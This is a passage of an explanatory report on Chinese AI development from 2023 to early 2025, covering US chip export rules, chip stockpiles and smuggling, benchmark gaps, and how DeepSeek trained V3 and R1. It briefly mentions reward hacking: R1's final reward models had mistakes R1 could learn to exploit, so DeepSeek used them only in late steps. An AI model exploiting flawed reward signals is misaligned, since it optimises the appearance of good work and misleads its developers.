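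The Frontier Model Forum's later rule is easier to meet. It requires a model to outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. ChatGPT turned one year old on November 30, 2023, the day Alibaba released Qwen-72B, so the model to beat was GPT-3.5. OpenAI had reported MMLU scores of 70.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4. Alibaba reported 77.4 for Qwen-72B, 01.AI 76.3 for Yi-34B and DeepSeek 71.3 for its 67-billion-parameter model, so all three pass on MMLU. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the base version of Qwen-72B scored 35 per cent against 48 for GPT-3.5, so whether it qualifies depends on the test. In March 2024 GPT-4 reached twelve months of deployment and became the model to beat, which raised the threshold steeply.

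None of the models with published figures qualifies by training compute. Qwen-72B, which used the most compute of the models with exact figures, reached about an eighth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a sixteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. ERNIE 4.0 and the other closed models might have used more, but no published figures show that any of them crossed the threshold. California's revenue test applies only to developers that meet its compute test, so it cannot be applied here. The results that Chinese developers released in 2023 do not show whether any model met the criterion of dangerous capabilities, because they cover school subjects, mathematics and programming but not weapons or serious hacking.

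The list of organisations also changes if the criterion is official recognition. The British summit of November 2023 included Alibaba and Tencent but not DeepSeek. Alibaba released Qwen-72B about four weeks later. DeepSeek released its first large language model, the programming model DeepSeek Coder, on November 2 and its first general-purpose one, DeepSeek LLM, at the end of the month.

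## Which chips Chinese labs could buy, October 2022 to the end of 2024

The supply of chips may partly explain why the Chinese labs that published figures for 2023 used so much less training compute than OpenAI. The US government began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China in August 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, then issued general rules in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Each rule left some useful chips on sale, and none took away chips that Chinese companies already owned.

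### Why the links between chips matter

An Nvidia A100 is rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve about a third of that. At that rate, one A100 would take about 6,400 years to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-4, and 25,000 working together would take about three months.

Developers also need many chips because the data for training a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. The usual training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, covering the parameter itself, its gradient and some running averages. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, therefore needs about 2.8 terabytes. The larger version of the A100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes at least 35 of them to hold this data.

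Developers can divide training among chips in several ways. They can give copies of the model different pieces of text and average the gradients, or put successive layers of the network on different chips. They can also split a single layer across several chips, which must then exchange partial results every time a token passes through it. This last method requires the most communication, so developers usually use it only among the eight chips inside one server, which Nvidia connects with a fast link called NVLink. The network between servers carries roughly a tenth as much data per chip. A chip waiting for data does no useful work, so a regulator can weaken a cluster by limiting either the speed of its chips or the speed of their links.

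### The two tests of October 2022

The first restriction came in a letter to Nvidia on August 26, 2022. The US government told the company that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that equalled the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip connections. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* put the affected sales for that quarter at $400 million. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported that, days later, the government allowed Nvidia to keep handling A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 1, 2023. That permission appears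 to have protected Nvidia's supply chain rather than its sales to Chinese customers.

BIS turned the same idea into a general rule in October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip that met two conditions:

- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out ordinary memory;
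- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to at least 4,800.

BIS had set both limits at or just below the level of the A100, which exchanges exactly 600 gigabytes per second and scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 exceeds both limits by a wide margin. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The chip controls took effect on October 21, 2022.

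The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one feature to avoid them. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in March 2023. Its links also ran at 400 gigabytes per second, down from the H100's 900, but it kept the H100's full speed for the operations used in AI training. Chinese companies could buy both chips without a licence.

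The slower links made training less efficient but did not prevent it. Reuters reported in May 2023 that the modified chips could take 10 to 30 per cent longer on some AI tasks than Nvidia's best US chips. Tencent still expected the H800 to cut the training time of its largest model to four days, from 11 on its earlier machines. Developers could also reorganise the work so that chips exchanged less data. DeepSeek later trained V3 without tensor parallelism, the way of splitting individual layers across chips that relies most heavily on NVLink.

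### October 2023: total processing performance and density

A year later BIS concluded that chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), rewrote the definition. It dropped the interconnect test altogether, as the National Law Review also notes, and replaced the old measure of speed with total processing performance, or TPP:

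TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. Data sheets usually give the doubled figure already. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. When a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

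Companies had complained that they could calculate a chip's speed in several ways, and BIS agreed that the old notes did not give consistent results. The new notes define the bit length as the largest among the numbers being multiplied. Nvidia also advertises speeds about twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rule excludes these. Using those higher speeds by mistake would give the H100 a TPP of more than 31,000.

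Under a limit on TPP alone, manufacturers could have avoided the rule by selling smaller chips in larger numbers. If Nvidia divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, under the limit of 4,800, and the four together would match the original's performance. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4, and each quarter would have the same density.

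The strictest controls applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. BIS also defined an intermediate group of data-centre chips, which had a density below 5.92 and either a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could notify BIS and ship these chips to China if the government raised no objection within 25 days.

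Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 among the chips affected. The last three have no NVLink, so the 2022 rule would have allowed their sale however fast they were.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 enter the intermediate group at a density of 1.6, but slower chips like the H20 enter it only at 3.2. The H20's density is about 2.9 if its silicon is the same size as the H100's. BIS no longer limited the links between chips, so Nvidia restored them to 900 gigabytes per second.

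| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Link bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2020 to August 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | never |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | from early 2024, still on sale at the end of the year |

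The H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's computing speed, which makes it a poor chip for pre-training. It is better at running trained models, because generating text one token at a time depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 reads its memory slightly faster than the H100.

BIS also extended the controls beyond China, citing reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The new rule required licences for exports to more than 40 countries and regions, according to TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023), though BIS would normally approve applications for countries outside its arms-embargo group. A company headquartered in China needed a licence for the controlled chips wherever its data centre was.

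### The time left for stockpiling

BIS announced the 2023 rule on October 17 and planned to apply it from November 17. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fortune (2023) summarised. But on October 23, six days after the announcement, the US government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as described in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

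Some companies had asked for longer notice so that they could adapt to the rules, but BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. Chinese companies had a larger opportunity to stock up in the year between the two rules, when they could legally buy the A800 and, for about seven months, the H800. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected the curbs to have no meaningful near-term effect on the company's results because demand elsewhere was so strong, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

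### December 2024: high-bandwidth memory

The last rule of the period dealt with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right next to the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Without such memory, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) required a licence for memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. All HBM then in production exceeded that limit. Each HBM stack in the 80-gigabyte A100, for example, moves about 400 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so it moves between 3 and 4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

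The main target was China's own chip industry. BIS wrote that AI chips designed in China relied on imported HBM, and that it wanted to slow the country's attempts to produce such chips. Some labs particularly needed a domestic supplier. iFlytek had been on the US Entity List since 2019, so it needed a licence to receive most American technology, and it trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function was processing, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with its HBM.

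Exporters had until December 31, 2024 to comply, so the memory rule had almost no effect on training in 2024. Chinese companies had also prepared for it. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling HBM from Samsung, and that China had accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

### What the labs owned

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, built its main cluster in 2021, more than a year before the first restriction. The cluster had about 10,000 A100s and cost around a billion yuan. It used a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into a standard server slot. DeepSeek's engineers later wrote that it achieved nearly the same performance as Nvidia's own systems at about half the cost. In 2023 the Chinese business publication 36Kr wrote that High-Flyer was one of at most five companies in China with over 10,000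 advanced GPUs.

At a third of their rated speed, 10,000 A100s perform about 8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. This is two and a half times what was needed to train DeepSeek-V3, but less than half of the estimate for GPT-4.

The large internet companies bought far more. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The October 2023 rule put the 2024 delivery at risk. Fortune summarised a report that Nvidia might have to cancel Chinese orders worth $5 billion.

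The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2023 Tencent bought 50,000 chips of the H100 generation, Baidu 30,000, Alibaba 25,000 and ByteDance 20,000, while Microsoft and Meta bought 150,000 each. The Chinese companies' chips would have been H800s. By these outside estimates, the four Chinese companies together bought fewer than either American one. The companies' own remarks also suggest large stocks. In November 2023 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it had enough H800s to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. Baidu said its reserves would last another year or two, and Kai-Fu Lee said that 01.AI had bought enough chips for about 18 months.

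Chip counts overstate how much computing power Chinese companies bought in 2024. Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year, including H20s, while Microsoft bought 485,000 H100-generation chips. If all of one company's 230,000 chips were H20s, their combined speed would match that of about 34,000 H100s. The true figure is probably higher for ByteDance, which also used faster chips abroad.

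Estimates of DeepSeek's own chip stock conflict. The company's report on V3 describes only the cluster used to train that model, which had 2,048 H800s. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, but he gave no evidence. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000, but it counted all chips based on the H100's design. It suggested that these included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and said that DeepSeek had ordered many H20s.

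If the remaining 30,000 in that estimate were H20s, DeepSeek's stock would have been as fast as about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang's claim implies. SemiAnalysis did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check its numbers, and an order does not prove delivery. DeepSeek itself has described only the High-Flyer A100s and the 2,048 H800s in the total. Any H100s in China would have arrived outside the licensing system, since Nvidia could never freely sell that chip there.

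### Smuggling

Vendors in China openly sold restricted chips. In June 2023 Reuters found sellers in Shenzhen's electronics market offering single A100s for about $20,000, roughly double the usual price. By 2024 some deals were much larger. A businessman told the *New York Times* that his company had shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's best chips from Hong Kong to mainland China in a $103 million transaction.

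The most careful estimate of how many chips were smuggled is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. This range is too wide to tell how important smuggling was. If the median is right and most of the chips were H100s, smuggling supplied about as much computing speed as the roughly one million H20s that SemiAnalysis had forecast would be sold legally that year. At the low end of the range, it supplied less than a tenth as much.

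The total is also a poor guide to how much smuggled chips helped individual labs. A few hundred chips at a university don't help with a large training run, which needs thousands of matching chips in one place, with working network equipment and preferably the manufacturer's support. Smuggled chips can still help a lab indirectly by running smaller jobs.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab could also legally rent the chips it could not buy. Export rules apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, but a customer who logs in to a foreign data centre receives only the results of the computation. The 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from equipping their own overseas data centres with these chips without a licence, but they could still rent chips in data centres owned by others. BIS asked cloud companies to comment on possible further rules, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department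 proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. It had not finalised that rule by the end of the year.

Chinese organisations rented chips for small and large jobs. Reuters found in public tender documents that Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for access to A100s and H100s on Amazon's cloud. ByteDance rented H100s from the American company Oracle, according to *The Information*, and used data centres in Malaysia. A lab that rents chips to train its best model must send its data and code to a foreign company and can lose access if the rules change.

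No estimate of rented capacity is as good as even the rough one for smuggling. Cloud companies do not publish how much they sell to Chinese customers, and a customer can sign up through a broker or a subsidiary in Singapore. Rented capacity may have mattered a great deal to ByteDance. Smaller labs seem to have depended more on chips inside China.

### How far the controls limited training by the end of 2024

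By a rough calculation, the controls left Tencent room for a much larger training run than its largest published language model of 2024 required. If Omdia's estimate for 2023 is right, all 50,000 of Tencent's H800s, running in one cluster for 90 days at a third of their rated speed, would have performed about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds even the Californian threshold. The 2024 model, Hunyuan-Large, has 52 billion active parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixtieth as much.

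Tencent could not have used all its H800s for one training run. It also needed chips for experiments, cloud customers and running its products, and the H800s were probably spread over several sites. But even a small part of them would have been enough to train a much larger model, so the controls were not the immediate limit on the size of Tencent's training runs in 2024.

DeepSeek had fewer chips to spare. In July 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. It still trained V3 that year, using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on the H800, a chip Nvidia had been unable to sell to China for more than a year. Such stocks delayed the effect of the 2023 rule for as long as they remained useful.

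The controls mattered more for the next size of model. Matching Grok 3's estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, with chips running at a third of their rated speed, would take about 137,000 H100s or 900,000 H20s. That is nearly all the H20s that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell in China in 2024. Tencent's 50,000 H800s would have needed about eight months, running nothing else. By the end of 2024, Chinese labs could still train models on the scale of GPT-4 with chips they had bought legally, but a run the size of Grok 3's was out of practical reach for nearly all of them unless they rented chips abroad or bought smuggled ones in very large numbers.

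## From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1: how Chinese labs closed in, 2023 to January 2025

In mid-2023, opinions differed on how far Chinese labs were behind OpenAI. KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* reported that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, believed his company's model was only minimally different from ChatGPT, and that iFlytek claimed its Spark model matched ChatGPT in key areas. In June, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese labs were well behind, citing Chinese researchers who had told them that the country's language models trailed the best American ones by at least two or three years. They added that Chinese labs relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad, which would make it hard for them to lead.

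Two months earlier, Ding and Xiao had judged that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones, but their study only covered the period up to the end of 2022, before GPT-4 was released.

### Which claims held up

The sceptics' figure fitted the recent past, since GLM-130B had taken a little over two years to match GPT-3, but it was too pessimistic for the next two years. The table pairs leading US models with Chinese models that later matched them on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

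| US model | Score | Chinese model at that level | Score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 116.6 | Yi-34B, November 2023 | 117.3 | 11 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 125.5 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.5 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 129.3 | 4 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 135.3 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.3 | 4 months |
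| o1, December 2024 | 142.3 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 141.8 | nearly 6 months |

DeepSeek-V3 may have reached o1-preview's level a few weeks before R1 did. But Epoch AI gives V3's December 2024 and March 2025 versions a single score of 136.5, which probably overstates how capable the December version was.

The claims by Baidu and iFlytek are harder to judge because both companies kept their models closed. "ChatGPT" was also ambiguous by then, since the free version ran on GPT-3.5 and subscribers could use GPT-4. 01.AI matched GPT-3.5 in November 2023, so parity with that model was at least conceivable that year. Claiming parity with GPT-4 in mid-2023 was not realistic, because no Chinese model reached GPT-4's score until almost a year later.

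Observers were slow to revise their estimates of the American lead in 2024. In April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Chinese companies were possibly two years behind the leading American ones. In May, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put the gap at two to three years. DeepSeek-V2, released that same month, matched a 14-month-old model. By December, opinion had changed. On December 25, the day before DeepSeek released V3, Semafor's *China is catching up to US tech rivals* (2024) quoted a former OpenAI researcher who thought China was "catching up faster". The article also reported that the *Wall Street Journal* expected limited access to the best chips to widen the gap.

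The sceptics' other argument, that Chinese labs depended on foreign research, was truer of 2023 than of 2024. 01.AI had built Yi-34B on Llama's published architecture. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, largely agreed with the criticism. He told 36Kr in July 2024 that the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people spoke of. By then, though, his own company was publishing methods that foreign researchers would soon copy.

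### From Yi-34B to Qwen2.5

After Yi-34B and Qwen-72B, Zhipu made the next notable attempt to match GPT-4, launching GLM-4 in January 2024 and keeping its weights private. Zhipu reported that the model scored 81.5 per cent on the MMLU examination, compared with 86.4 for the original GPT-4, and 72 per cent on HumanEval, compared with GPT-4's 67. By the company's own figures, GLM-4 was close to GPT-4 and ahead on some tests. However, developers choose which results to publish, and they can raise a model's score on a well-known test without making the model better in general.

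DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek released with open weights on May 7, 2024, offers firmer evidence. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes it as the strongest open-weight mixture-of-experts model of its time. Its index score of 125.5 tied with GPT-4's 125.8, though both scores are quite uncertain, with Epoch AI giving ranges of 118 to 128 for V2 and 119 to 130 for GPT-4.

The 14-month lag was long, but the score gap in May 2024 may have been small. Two of the leading American models, GPT-4 Turbo (released in April) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 127.2 and 126.6, only a point or so more than GPT-4, which was over a year old. (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3, but Epoch AI took that score from versions released after DeepSeek-V2.) When the top scores hardly rise, a small shortfall in points can amount to a lag of many months. Qwen2.5-72B, released in September, scored under four points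 more than DeepSeek-V2, which cut the lag from 14 months to four. The lag in months therefore exaggerates how suddenly Chinese labs improved in 2024.

Alibaba improved its models mainly by using more training compute. Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, was trained with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 125.3. Qwen2.5-72B has about the same number of parameters but was trained with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, with about a fifth of the training compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 open-weight models that Alibaba released in the Qwen2.5 family in 2024.

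DeepSeek followed a different route. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took less than half the compute of Qwen2.5-72B, and V3 scores seven points higher.

### How DeepSeek saved computation

V3 inherited its two main design ideas from V2, which had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion of them for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the network chooses them. In most layers there is one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 smaller experts, of which the router picks eight. For each expert the router computes a score that measures how well the expert suits the token. It takes the eight highest scores, scales them so that they add up to one, and uses them as weights:

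output = input + shared expert(input) + g₁ × expert₁(input) + … + g₈ × expert₈(input)

Here g₁ to g₈ are the weights of the chosen experts. Many small experts allow more combinations than a few large ones, and the shared expert can learn the processing common to all tokens, so the others don't each have to.

A router can easily fall into the habit of using a few favourite experts. The rest then learn little, and the chips that hold them stand idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse because it pushes tokens towards unsuitable experts. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it makes its choice. After every training step the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts slightly and raises that of neglected ones. The bias has no effect on the weights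 g, so it changes which experts a token reaches but not how much each one contributes. (DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.)

The other idea from V2, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A language model generates each token using a mechanism called attention, which draws on every earlier token. For each earlier token, the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer. In a long conversation, these lists can take up more of the chip's memory than anything except the parameters, and the chip has to read all of them to produce each new token. DeepSeek's method compresses the keys and values into one short list and stores only that, plus a few numbers to mark the token's position. The network reconstructs the keys and values from the short list when it needs them.

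V3 has 128 attention heads, which process the preceding text in parallel, and each head's keys and values consist of 128 numbers each. Conventional attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 512 + 64 = 576, about 57 times fewer. Many rival models already stored less by letting several heads share the same keys and values, so DeepSeek's advantage over them was smaller, but it was still large enough to make V2 very cheap to run. DeepSeek's low prices in May 2024 started a price war, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu cut their prices within weeks.

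V3 added training with 8-bit numbers. Most labs used 16-bit numbers for the large matrix multiplications that take up nearly all of the training time. Nvidia's H800 can in theory do those multiplications twice as fast in 8 bits, and the results take half the memory. But an 8-bit number can represent at most 256 values. The usual remedy is to rescale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one just fits, but a single extreme value can then squeeze all the others towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled in small groups instead, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. Each group had 128 numbers for the data passing through the network, and was a block of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

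DeepSeek's engineers also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. They moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, and kept sensitive components, including the router and the attention mechanism, in higher precision. To check the method, they trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the training loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

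DeepSeek designed parts of V3 to work around the H800's slower links between chips, a result of the 2022 export rule. A mixture-of-experts model constantly sends tokens between chips, and V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, which processes two batches at once so that one can use the network while the other uses the processors. As a result, almost all of the communication took place while the chips were computing.

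### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and published how long it took. The prices in the table assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
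| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had used far more chips than it admitted. The published figures are at least consistent with each other. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated at six FLOP per active parameter for each training token. Over the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 35 per cent of an H800's rated 16-bit speed and about 17 per cent of its 8-bit speed. Other labs reach similar rates in 16-bit training. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek used only the chips it reported, but nothing about V3 implies that it used more.

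The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the price, which covers one successful run, excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The price also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million. SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion, based on its disputed count of the company's chips.

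The post-training figure is also low because the table covers only V3's official training. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early model from its R1 series, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the table excludes the cost of creating that model.

The $5.6 million can therefore fairly be compared with the estimated computing cost of another model's final training run. It is not what a newcomer would have to spend to build V3, and many newspapers misleadingly compared it with the billions that American companies spend each year on data centres.

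### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to make the model work through problems at length, but it didn't publish the method and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview the same month. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with open weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that described the training method.

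DeepSeek first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, from V3's base model, which had only been pre-trained. DeepSeek gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic with answers that a computer could check, but no examples of good reasoning. A response earned one reward for the right answer and another for placing its reasoning between the required markers.

The learning method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, and DeepSeek had introduced it in an earlier paper on mathematical models. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. The training software gives each answer a reward r and then works out its advantage A, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

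Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Two other terms in the objective keep any single update from changing the model too much. If all the answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

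The usual method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network to predict how well an answer will turn out. That network is normally about as large as the model itself and uses a lot of memory and computation. GRPO replaces it with the group's average reward. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO rewards an answer relative to the others in its group, so with graded rewards the best of several bad answers can still count as a success.

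R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7 per cent. The responses also grew much longer as the model began to check its work and try other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly. DeepSeek presented the longer responses as something the model had learned because they helped. That is probably mostly true, since both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length late in training. But *OR Else* (2026) cites a finding that GRPO's standard objective can favour longer responses, so some of the growth may have been a side effect of the objective.

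R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it on thousands of readable examples. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, which made the results slightly worse but easier to follow. Next, DeepSeek had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones and trained on them along with general material such as writing. This training used about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety. These rewards came from other models whose mistakes R1 could learn to exploit, so DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

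These extra stages only slightly improved performance in competition mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8 per cent, two points above R1-Zero. They helped much more with programming contests and with following instructions. On one test of instruction-following, the score rose from 46.6 to 83.3.

### R1 beside o1

OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, 2024, about six weeks before DeepSeek released R1. The table compares R1's results in *DeepSeek-R1* with those OpenAI reported for o1's December version.

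| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems (%) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs (%) | 49.2 | 48.9 |

Most of the differences are too small to matter. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the 0.6-point gap is less than a fifth of one problem. Only the science test shows a clear lead for o1. Each company also tested its own model, and the test conditions may have differed.

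Epoch AI's index shows a somewhat larger gap, with R1 at 139.3 and o1 at 142.3, though the uncertainty ranges overlap by about a point. On this measure, R1 was clearly better than o1-preview and probably a little worse than o1. DeepSeek caught up with o1 when it updated R1 in May 2025.

The tests in the table mostly consist of the kind of problem DeepSeek trained R1 on, with short answers that a program can check. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines, often reasoned too long about simple questions, and was hardly better than V3 at software engineering. Unlike o1, R1 also couldn't read images. At launch, however, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, and anyone with enough hardware could run R1 themselves.

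### Did R1 show that export controls had failed?

On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Many investors and commentators concluded that a lab with few chips had matched OpenAI. They inferred that American chip controls had failed and that demand for chips might drop.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) called hardware controls futile in *Whack-a-Chip* in November, before R1's release. Their main example was Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. According to the model's published documentation, Tencent trained it on H20s, which the 2023 rule still allowed. They argued that better software, including mixture-of-experts designs and lower-precision numbers, lets developers get around limits on chip speed.

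Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the opposing view in an essay in January 2025. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year. V3's cost was therefore roughly what one should expect, he wrote, for a somewhat weaker model released some months after its American rivals. He argued that R1 had appeared at an unusual moment, when reasoning models were new and even a small amount of reinforcement learning brought large gains, so several labs could produce a good one cheaply. He expected companies with more chips to regain their advantage once labs spent heavily on reinforcement learning as well. Amodei had an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has lobbied for tighter export controls.

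#### The chips

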